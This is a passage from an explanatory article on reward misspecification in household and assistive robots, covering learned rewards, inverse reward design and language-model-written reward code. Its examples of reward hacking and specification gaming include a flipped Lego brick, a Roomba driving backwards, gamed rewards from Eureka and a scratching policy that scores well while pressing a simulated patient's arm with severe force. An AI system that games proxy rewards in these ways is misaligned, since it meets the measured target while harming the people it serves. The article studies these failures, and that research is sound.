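# Reward misspecification and the robustness of learned objectives in home and assistive robots

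## What a reward function is and why homes make it hard to write

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action of a robot. In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries many behaviors, receives these numbers, and adjusts itself to raise the total. Researchers use this method to train robots for housework, such as tidying and folding laundry, and assistive robots, which help people eat or scratch an itch when they cannot easily do so themselves. If the reward function leaves out something that the people in the house want, training does not teach the robot to provide it, and the robot may learn to do the opposite if that scores slightly better.

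An older woman still sitting at the table after lunch asks a robot to clear it. She also wants the robot to leave the glass she is drinking from, keep its arm away from her face, carry the knife with the blade pointing away from her, leave her pills where she will look for them in the evening, and stop if she puts out a hand. She would never write any of this down, because a human helper would not need to be told.

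Even for a single cup, much of what people want goes unwritten. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pairs each of 308 objects, photographed on 70 cluttered surfaces, with five possible states and a suitable action for each state. A clean, empty cup should stay where it is, a full one belongs on a coaster, one with dried residue needs washing, one that holds pens needs its pens straightened, and a chipped one goes in the bin. Permission can also be limited. In *LUDIUS*, a benchmark of simulated households (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a resident who is asked about clearing a cup replies that the table will now have more room, which permits the robot to take only that cup. Other wishes concern things nobody can see. *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose gripper touches a contaminated tray and then the handle of a spoon.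 Washing the gripper afterwards leaves the spoon contaminated, so the robot can finish its task and still pass on the germs.

### States, policies and totals

The state, s, records facts about the scene, such as the angles of the robot's joints and the positions of the plates. An action is what the robot does next, such as closing its gripper. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task from start to end. The total reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy whose trajectories have the highest average total reward.

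A simple and common form of reward is linear:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) is a list of features, measured quantities such as the distance from a spoon to a mouth, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses three features for a robot that crosses a room with a rug: whether it goes on the rug, whether the rug gets dirty, and whether it reaches its goal. Because the reward is a weighted sum, one can add up each feature over the whole trajectory and apply the weights once at the end.

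Suppose the reward for clearing the table has one feature, the number of dishes that arrive in the kitchen, with a weight of 1. Plan A brings in six dishes but reaches across the woman's face twice. Plan B goes around her and brings in five before time runs out. Plan A wins, 6 to 5. Adding a second feature, the number of reaches across her face, with a weight of −1 lowers Plan A's score to 4, so Plan B wins. A weight of −0.4 would be too small, since Plan A would still lead by 5.2 to 5.

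The true reward is the scoring that would match what the woman wants (in simulations, experimenters pick a scoring and treat it as correct). The proxy reward is the scoring that training uses. Some differences between the two are harmless, such as doubling every weight, which doesn't change the ranking of plans. Reward misspecification is a difference that changes which behavior is best. If the true weight on reaching across her face is −1, a robot that follows Plan A loses one point of true reward compared with the best plan. This loss is called regret. Leaving a feature out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so if reaching is left out, one extra dish outweighs any number of reaches.

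### Three sources of a reward

A programmer can write the reward by hand, as in the example. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) says it is unclear how to do this for a task like cleaning a table. It warns that a simple approximation often produces behavior that scores well on the reward but isn't what the person wanted.

The alternative is a learned reward, which a program fits to what people do or say. In inverse reinforcement learning, a person demonstrates the task and the program looks for weights under which the demonstration makes sense. For that it needs a model of how people choose. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better behavior with exponentially higher probability:

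P(ξ) = exp(β·R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·R(ξ′))

Here ξ is the trajectory the person chose, R(ξ) is its total reward, and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have chosen. β measures how reliably the person chooses higher-reward trajectories. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, a β of zero means random choice, and as β grows toward infinity the person always picks the best option. With β at 1, a trajectory worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and one worth two points more about 7.4 times. Jeon and colleagues extend the formula to choices that people hardly notice making. For example, someone who switches the robot off has chosen not to let it continue, which is evidence that what it was about to do has a low reward.

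Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the exponential model on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. With the learned weights for turns and types of road, the predicted routes matched 79% of the distance the drivers covered, against 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone. They also point out that many sets of weights explain the same demonstrations, including all zeros, which make every behavior equally good. Their method guarantees that the learner does as well as the demonstrator wherever the demonstrations took place, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features. It does not identify the person's actual weights, and the sets that fit the demonstrations may favor different behavior in a different kitchen.

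Comparisons ask less of people. Someone watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the two totals into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

This is the exponential formula with two options and β = 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. If clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1, the chance that the person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. Training adjusts the reward until the probabilities fit the recorded answers. If the learned reward is a neural network, it is called a reward model.

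Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. This assumption lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps the probability from exceeding 95%, however large the difference in reward.

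Collecting more answers averages out random errors but not systematic ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticizes the standard approach for treating every departure from the reward as uniform noise. In a home, the departures may come from a person's physical limitations. A person with a stiff shoulder who demonstrates wiping a table will miss the far corner every time, and a program that relies on the exponential model will tend to give that corner a low weight. More demonstrations from the same person only make that weight look more certain.

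### Three failures that look alike

A reward can be wrong before any training starts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early statement of this problem, describes an imaginary robot that cleans an office. If its reward covers only moving a box across the room, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it is rewarded for using up cleaning supplies, which normally goes along with cleaning, it can pour bleach down the drain. Both are cases of reward hacking, behavior that earns a high proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. The office robot was a thought experiment, but by 2016 some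 programs had already won video games by exploiting glitches.

A learned reward can also fail by matching the true reward throughout its training data but departing from it in new situations, which is called reward misgeneralization. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The demonstrations fit both "avoid laptops" and "keep liquids away from things that water damages" equally well. A robot that learns the first rule will carry a dry book the long way around the laptop and a full glass straight over a phone. A learned reward can have this problem even if it scores well on new examples similar to its training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found this with a simulated feeding robot that moved its spoon behind the patient's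 head. Terminology varies, as Amin and colleagues class the laptop case as misspecification, while Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification.

A policy can also learn a different goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program on a video game, CoinRun, whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

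Giving a program its own reward as an input does not necessarily help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program kept following and kept losing points, even though the reward was among its inputs.

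Scoring the bad behavior with the reward function used in training can show which failure has occurred. If the behavior scores poorly, the policy is at fault, as in CoinRun, where running past the coin earns nothing. If it scores well, the reward is at fault, and one then has to check whether the reward was already wrong in the training situations or only went wrong in new ones. A robot can have more than one of these failures at once. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system with an imperfectly specified goal may also generalize badly from it.

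### What is special about homes

*HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) contrasts controlled factories with homes, where rooms are unstructured, people appear unpredictably, and a small error in perception or movement can injure someone. Layouts differ between homes, so each new home brings a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those the robot meets later. Policies can cope with some of this shift, and *π0.5* (2025) reports successful cleaning tasks in three homes absent from the training data. However, a policy's success in a new home does not show that a learned reward would still score the robot's behavior sensibly there.

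The person in the scene leans forward, turns her head and reaches for her glass while the robot works, and the next user may be unable to lift an arm at all. Users also have different preferences. Kwon and colleagues asked five people to choose the right way to tidy each object, and the five agreed on average only 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that some objects have no single right answer and that the robot has to ask. Chen and colleagues build such differences into their tasks. When a washable pad on the gripper gets dirty, one fixed set of reward weights cannot serve both a user who wants it washed to save spare parts and a user who wants it replaced to save water.

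Many harms at home are side effects of a harmless request. For *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated scenes in which carrying out the instruction causes harm, such as closing a microwave door while a cat is in its path. Today's large AI models know about cats and microwaves, and can supply much of what the reward leaves out. In the simulated households of Kim and colleagues, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 83.5% of 750 episodes, though only 77% of those built around several people with different wishes. But models often fail to act on what they know. When Chang and colleagues asked twelve models directly, ten judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes, and in about half of the harmful episodes the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard.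 After the team fine-tuned robot-control models on demonstrations that contained no hazards, those models got better at the tasks but caused more harm.

Examples of harm would help, but they are hard to collect in homes. Amodei and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but that putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet is a very bad idea. Collecting data in every new home also burdens the people who live there, as Amin and colleagues note. Failures are easy to produce in simulation, but only those the simulator can represent. Chang and colleagues started with 57 kinds of household hazard, drawn from safety standards and insurance surveys, and ended with 17. They merged some and excluded others that a robot arm could not cause. They excluded more because objects in the simulator are rigid and have no temperature or contents, and they excluded all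 hygiene hazards because it cannot show dirt on a surface.

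## Reward code written by people and by language models

A robot that earns a reward only for the finished job may never learn the job. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another one. Each attempt lasted 150 time steps, or 7.5 seconds. When the team gave a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for everything else, the arm made no progress, because random movements almost never end in a stack. So the team also rewarded the stages on the way, a practice called reward shaping:

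| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingertips close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

The arm receives these rewards again at every time step. A fuller version of the reward added two graded terms, one that rises as the fingers approach the brick and one that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carries the brick toward its place. With rewards for grasping and stacking alone, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reward for reaching made it learn to grasp sooner, but it still did not progress beyond grasping. It learned the whole task only with the graded terms.

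### A brick turned upside down

The grasping rule assumed that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper. But a brick's height depends on which point of it the program measures. In one version the program measured the wrong point, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down and was evidently then high enough to satisfy the rule.

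If the arm takes 50 steps to grasp and lift the brick, it collects 0.25 for each of the remaining 100 steps, 25 in total. An arm that flips the brick by step 50 also collects 25, and one that flips it by step 30 collects 30. Stacking would earn more. An arm that lifts the brick by step 50 and stacks it by step 100 collects 12.5 between those steps and 50 afterwards, 62.5 in total. But an arm learns by improving on what it has already tried, and if it has never stacked a brick by accident, it has no experience of anything better than the flip.

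Krakovna and colleagues described the reward as if it grew with the height of the brick's bottom face. A reader of the *Specification gaming* post on the forum LessWrong asked why the arm did not then put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. One of the authors replied that the arm received a fixed reward for passing 3 cm, so extra height added nothing. According to the post, a fuller rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, conditions that are obvious once somebody has watched the arm flip a brick.

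Another of the arm's failures is harder to spot in the code. Popov and colleagues found that it sometimes held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose the arm is holding the brick with 100 steps left, and would earn a total reward of 25 by holding on. If it lets go, it earns nothing for perhaps 10 steps, then 90 if the stack succeeds. An arm that succeeds once in five tries can expect 18, which is less than it gets by holding on. The designers had correctly ranked a stacked brick above a held one, but the learner adds up rewards over time, which reversed the order.

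The team also reduced the need for shaping by starting each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so many attempts began close to a finished stack. The arm then learned from only the plain reward for stacked bricks within a million time steps, which would take 16 robots less than an hour. This method requires someone to supply a trained controller or a human demonstration first.

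One anecdote about a real household machine involves a Roomba vacuum. Its owner, who posts as Custard Smingleigh, connected it to a neural network, rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The public list *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the owner's post, which says the vacuum learned to drive backwards "because there are no bumpers on the back". The owner gives no measurements, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, but the mechanism is plausible. A bumper signal is a good proxy for a collision as long as the vacuum drives forward, and the reward itself encouraged driving backwards. The same list includes a simulated pancake-making robot that threw the pancake as high as it could to keep it off the ground for longer.

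### Tuning until the robot behaves

Popov and colleagues found their mistakes by watching the arm, and most reward code is developed through similar trial and error. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train a program to drive, and wrote to some of the research teams. All eight teams that described how they had designed their reward had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of features, trained a policy, watched it drive, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded a way of driving as well as its results, for example staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian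 who is behaving unpredictably.

Tuning can leave large errors in the weights. Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Of the nine published rewards described in enough detail for the comparison, seven scored the crash higher. This mistake is easy to make. If a full trip earns 100 points and a collision loses 10, crashing halfway earns 50 − 10 = 40 points and staying parked earns 0.

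Raising the penalty to 150 puts the two trips in the right order, since the crash now totals −100, but the penalty is still far too lenient. A car that crashes on half its trips averages 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, the same as staying parked, so under this reward driving is better than parking for any car that crashes less often than that. To set the limit at one crash in 1,000 trips, the crash would have to total −99,900. The two rewards that had passed the first test failed this one. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would score better than staying parked for a driver who crashes about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

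Early in training the car crashes all the time, and under a realistic crash penalty the best behavior it can find is standing still. A designer who judges the reward by how well the car learns will therefore tend to lower the penalty. Knox and colleagues would keep the realistic penalty in the true reward and soften it only through temporary shaping, which ends as the car improves.

They also suspect that trial and error overfits the reward to the conditions of the trials. The designer tunes it with one learning algorithm and fairly short training runs, then probably trains the final policy for longer. A comparison between algorithms will favor the one used for tuning. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stronger learner can find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed. A reward that looked safe during tuning may therefore fail when the designer upgrades the algorithm.

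In 2021 Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Three of them later wrote *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) with Serena Booth and others, on two kinds of misdesign, overfitting and invalid task specifications. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods from the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic, cites that paper in saying that trial and error is laborious and error-prone even for experts. Some other researchers treat the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. Others compare its ranking of trajectories with a person's, for example by using a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

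### How Eureka writes a reward

Much of this work can now be left to a language model. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the system that most later ones build on or compare themselves with. It repeats the following steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and the source code of the simulator, without any reward that came with it. It writes a batch of candidate rewards as short Python programs.
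2. Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy under each candidate.
3. A success measure scores each policy, for example by the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task.
4. Eureka keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and drops the others.
5. The language model receives the score, together with a record of how each term of the winning reward changed during training, and writes a new batch based on the winner.

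*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round from an actual run, in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors. The best produced a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never pressed it. The best reward had separate terms for reaching the button, pressing it and staying centered on it. The record in step 5 shows the language model which of these terms changed during training. A term that stays flat gives the learner no signal to improve on, so it is a natural one to rescale or replace.

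In symbols, the search looks for

R* = argmax E[F(A(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward, A is the learning procedure that turns it into a policy, F is the success measure, and E averages over the randomness in training. What people want from the robot enters the formula only through F, which is itself a stand-in for the true reward. Because the formula also contains A, the search fits the reward to one learning procedure by design. Knox and colleagues regard such fitting as a hazard when people tune rewards by hand.

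### How often generated rewards fail

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures among the rewards that two such systems, Eureka and URDP, wrote for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. Some of them had also worked on URDP, the later system, in which a language model chooses the terms of the reward and a statistical search helps tune them.

| | Eureka | URDP |
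|---|---|---|
| High reward, but the task fails (gaming) | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| Reward and success both stay near zero (no useful learning signal) | 21.2% | 12.6% |

Nearly a third of Eureka's rewards and about a sixth of URDP's failed in one of two ways. In a task with a pair of scissors, the language model had added a reward for the scissors being open, so the hands held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward without finishing the task. For lifting a pot with both hands, it had rewarded the pot's upward speed, which fluctuated so much while the fingers were making contact that the hands learned nothing from it.

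These percentages describe the rewards that the systems generated, and the search discards many of them. Step 4 removes the scissors policy, for example, because its success rate is low. Gaming of this kind wastes computing time, and each round of the search took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. But Yang and colleagues detect gaming by comparing the reward with the success rate. If a policy exploits the success measure itself, both numbers are high and the policy counts as a success.

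They tried to remedy this by finding out beforehand which terms matter. They took the terms that Eureka and URDP had written for 14 of the tasks and gave equivalent ones a common name, so that the position of the scissors and the position of the pot both became "object position". For each task they combined the terms with many sets of weights, trained a policy under each combination, and recorded its success rate. A term probably matters if changing its weight changes the success rate, and probably doesn't if the success rate never changes, even if the term sounds relevant.

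A statistical model turns these results into a first draft of a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those it influences. A second stage corrects the draft against step-by-step recordings of the hands. It separates lasting influences from brief ones, such as the moment a ball touches a palm, and is less likely to change arrows that had high confidence in the first stage. The language model then receives a list of the arrows, with instructions to use only terms that connect to the success score through a chain of arrows leading to it. Every other term gets a weight of zero. The language model writes a batch of 16 rewards for the new task and doesn't revise them.

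On the six tasks the team had held back, rewards written this way reached an average success rate of 85%. When the language model had to guess the graph from the task description, the average fell to 9%, so the experiments contributed far more than the model's general knowledge did. The team also recorded a real robot under human remote control, with 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. On average, the rewards scored the successful attempt above the failed one in 96.5% of pairs. For rewards from an unaided language model, the figure was 53.9%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. However, the team did not train a real robot on these rewards. Yang and colleagues also do not report how often their own rewards were gamed, and show only curves for selected tasks in which reward and success rise together.

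The larger worry for a home robot is that the graph includes only factors that lead to the success score, and the instructions call for removing any term that has no effect on that score. If success for the table-clearing robot means the number of dishes that reach the kitchen, a penalty for reaching across the woman's face does not raise the score, so nothing in the method would preserve the penalty.

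### High scores and rough handling

The systems that followed Eureka vary almost every part of its loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilds 14 published methods in one program and compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks. The same language model wrote every reward, and five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards in parallel, performed somewhat better than the other five, whose results were hard to distinguish.

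The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy by the point in its training at which it earned the most of its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

Adding a few simple choices to an existing method was enough to beat all six.

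Gains shrank with more rounds, probably because the language model mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed a reward's structure. The rewards also didn't come closer to the ones that specialists had written for the same tasks. The researchers measured this distance for four of the methods on ten robot-arm tasks. Between the first round and the last, it shrank significantly in one of the 40 combinations and grew in ten. A reward's distance from the specialists' version also had almost no relation to how well its policy scored. So a successful search doesn't show that the winning code expresses what the specialists meant.

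Some of the tasks came from Assistax, a set of simulations in which a robot arm helps a patient, for instance by feeding them, brushing their teeth or scratching an itch. One scratching policy earned at least 75% of the reward that Assistax supplies for the task, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did badly on Assistax's separate score for the patient's preferences, which the search had not used. On these tasks, the methods that optimize a benchmark's own numbers ranked candidates by the supplied reward, so they could rank a policy highly even if it hurt the patient.

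Two simulated humanoid tasks show that the supplied rewards can be at fault. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. To rule out the training as the cause, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backward and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

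Some methods replace the benchmark score with an AI model that judges the robot from images, in this study 20 frames per attempt. This helps only if the images show what matters. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips for how fully the robot had done its task. On simple arm tasks such as opening a drawer, their ratings followed the benchmark score closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. On the assistive tasks, the correlation was only 0.36. The raters were also more generous than the benchmark on these tasks, because the arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching anything. The images also could not show force. The AI judge was about as accurate as the people on poor and middling policies, but its error nearly doubled on the best policies, which a search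 must distinguish between.

The study had only two raters, both also authors, and used only one language model to write the rewards. But a single policy that presses that hard and still scores well is enough to show that the score leaves something out.

Automation deals with most of the mistakes that Popov and colleagues made. If Eureka had written a reward with the wrong reference point on the brick, the arm would have flipped the brick instead of stacking it, and Eureka would have discarded the reward in step 4. Automation also deals with an arm that won't let go, reward terms that teach nothing, and code that crashes. It doesn't help if the error is in the success measure. If the Roomba's owner had run such a search and defined success as distance covered without a bumper signal, the search would have selected the reward that was best at making the vacuum drive backwards. A person who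 tunes a reward by hand watches the robot and may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure. A search that trains 40 policies and compares their scores can't notice such a problem, and the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits the flaw in the success measure.

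## Treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants

A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error stops when the robot behaves well in the places where it has run. The finished reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those places, but not elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this observation. The program estimates which true rewards could have led the designer to write the given one and plans cautiously where they differ, rather than optimizing the written reward literally.

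### From one written reward to many possible ones

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior, by the designer's own true standard, in the environment they have in mind. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̄(w̃))

Here w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, w is a candidate for the true weights, and M is the environment the designer had in mind, such as a test apartment. φ̄(w̃) lists the feature totals that the robot collects on average when it optimizes w̃ in M, so w·φ̄(w̃) is the true reward of the resulting behavior if w is correct. β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The formula applies the same exponential model of human choice as before, but to choosing a reward function instead of a trajectory.

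Bayes' rule turns the formula around:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̄(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β · w·φ̄(v)) dv

The prior, P(w), is how plausible the candidate was before the designer wrote anything. The posterior, on the left-hand side, is how plausible it is afterwards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward v the designer could have written, so that the probabilities of all possible written rewards add up to 1.

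An invented example shows how much Z matters. A robot carries towels, and its designer has seen it only on tile and carpet. In the test apartment, it can reach the linen closet by taking five steps on tile or three on carpet. The written reward subtracts 1 point for each step on tile and 2 for each step on carpet, so the robot takes the tile route, which scores −5, over the carpet route, which scores −6. To keep the sum short, suppose the designer could have written only one other reward, and that reward would have sent the robot over the carpet.

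If a carpet step truly costs 2, then with β at 1 the designer writes the tile-favoring reward with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶), about 73%. If a carpet step truly costs 1, the carpet route is worth −3, and the probability is e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), about 12%. The written reward therefore favors a true cost of 2 over a true cost of 1 by about six to one. The numerator is e⁻⁵ in both cases because the tile route touches no carpet. The probabilities differ only because the denominator, Z, also includes the carpet route, which the designer passed up.

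Z is very hard to compute for realistic rewards, because the integral runs over infinitely many rewards and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one to find out what the robot would do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of rewards. The other uses the normalizing term from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which amounts to pretending that the designer demonstrated the robot's behavior in the test apartment β times.

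### A wet floor

Now the towel robot enters a home where someone has just mopped part of the hall. The test apartment had no wet floor, so the feature "wet steps" was zero on every route there. The true weight on wet steps is multiplied by that zero and affects neither the exponential nor Z, so the posterior for this weight is the same as the prior. The designer wrote nothing about wet floors, which amounts to a weight of zero, but a weight of −4 would have produced the same behavior in the apartment.

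Suppose the prior gives equal probability to 0, −1 and −4. The direct route takes four steps on dry tile and two on wet tile, and the way around takes eight steps on dry tile.

| True weight on a wet step | Direct route | Way around |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| −1 | −6 | −8 |
| −4 | −12 | −8 |
| Average of the three | −7.3 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −12 | −8 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally uses the top row and drives through the water. A robot that maximizes the average does the same, though only just. A risk-averse planner compares the worst cases and goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a planner of this last kind:

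ξ* = argmax over ξ of the minimum over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ)

The wᵢ are sets of weights drawn from the posterior, and ξ* is the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward. Taking the minimum separately at each time step is more cautious and worked better in the experiments. With a minimum over the whole route, a single sampled set of weights has to assign low reward to every kind of ground at once, and a small sample may not contain such a set.

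### The lava experiments

The researchers tested the method on small grid maps. In the scenario, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps are 5% lava, which she never considered. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the simplest version, the robot has a feature for lava, but nothing in Alice's map shows what its weight should be. In another version, two sensors agree about all the terrain on Alice's map but disagree about lava, which one classifies as grass and the other as the target. A robot that takes her reward literally can enter the lava to collect the reward for reaching the target. The robot that used the inferred posterior reliably avoided lava in both versions. In the version with two sensors, it headed for the target that both sensors identified.

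Real hazards rarely have a ready-made feature, so the team also removed the one for lava. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice's reward was a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. Lava produced numbers unlike any of these. Rewards that agreed on the safe terrain therefore gave lava very different scores, and the cautious planner avoided it about as well as before. Results were much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target and the reward used only that label, because there was a fair chance that the classifier would label at least one lava square as the target.

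### A separate reward for each room

The method above still leaves Alice to write a single reward that works everywhere she tests it. This is frustrating, because a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one room often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combined them:

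P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(w̃₁ | w, M₁) · … · P(w̃ₙ | w, Mₙ)

Each factor after the prior applies the earlier designer model to one environment. The written rewards may give the same feature different weights, since each reward is evidence only through the behavior it produces in its own room. A reward written for a room without a vase leaves the weight on vases undetermined, but a reward written for another room can determine it.

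In two online studies, Ratner and colleagues compared this method with the usual practice of writing a single reward for all environments. Thirty people designed rewards for grid maps, and 60 did so for a simulated Jaco arm with seven joints. The arm's reward had four weights, for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Participants saw the target path and moved sliders until the robot followed it. On average across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. To check whether the inference accounted for the whole gain, the researchers also applied it to the single reward, and separate rewards still did better.

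The advantage of designing a reward for each room separately depends on how much of the problem each room contains. In follow-up studies with five kinds of terrain, separate design was clearly better when each map contained three or four of them. With only two, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. Homes probably suit the method, since few rooms have a stove, a bed and a staircase. However, the researchers showed participants what good behavior was, and deciding that is the harder part of the job in a real home. The planner also used the average of the posterior, so the combined reward was not cautious, and the robot would have driven through the water in the mopped hall.

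### Letting the program pick the next test

Someone still has to think of testing the robot on a wet floor. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates this step. After each reward the designer writes, the program searches a large set of environments and proposes the one where the designer's next answer should narrow the posterior most. In the towel example, it could propose a hall with a wet shortcut. A true weight of 0 or −1 would send the robot through the water and a weight of −4 would send it around, so the designer's reaction would rule out some candidate weights, while another dry apartment would rule out none.

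They tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones, with about 274,000 possible starting arrangements. With simulated designers, the proposed arrangements reduced regret faster than random ones, and also did better than those that looked hardest, with the cars and cones closest together. One useful proposal was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

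Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards. Rewards based on the proposed arrangements led to the fewest violations of seven driving rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Some of the failures that the experts rated as most serious broke none of these rules, including several in which the car narrowly missed another car.

The program can only propose environments that its simulator can represent. If the simulator doesn't model water on the floor, for example, the program will never propose a mopped hall. He and Dragan note that the method works best if the set of test environments covers everything the robot will meet, and that anything outside it can still cause unexpected failures after deployment.

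### What the state of a room reveals

People have usually lived in a home for years before a robot arrives, so the state of the home is also evidence of what they want. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a clean floor. If the residents wanted the floor dirty, it would be dirty, and if they didn't care, someone would have walked across it in dirty shoes by now, so they probably want it clean.

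The method they developed with others, which Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) present in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, asks how likely the present state would be under each candidate reward:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(τ | w)

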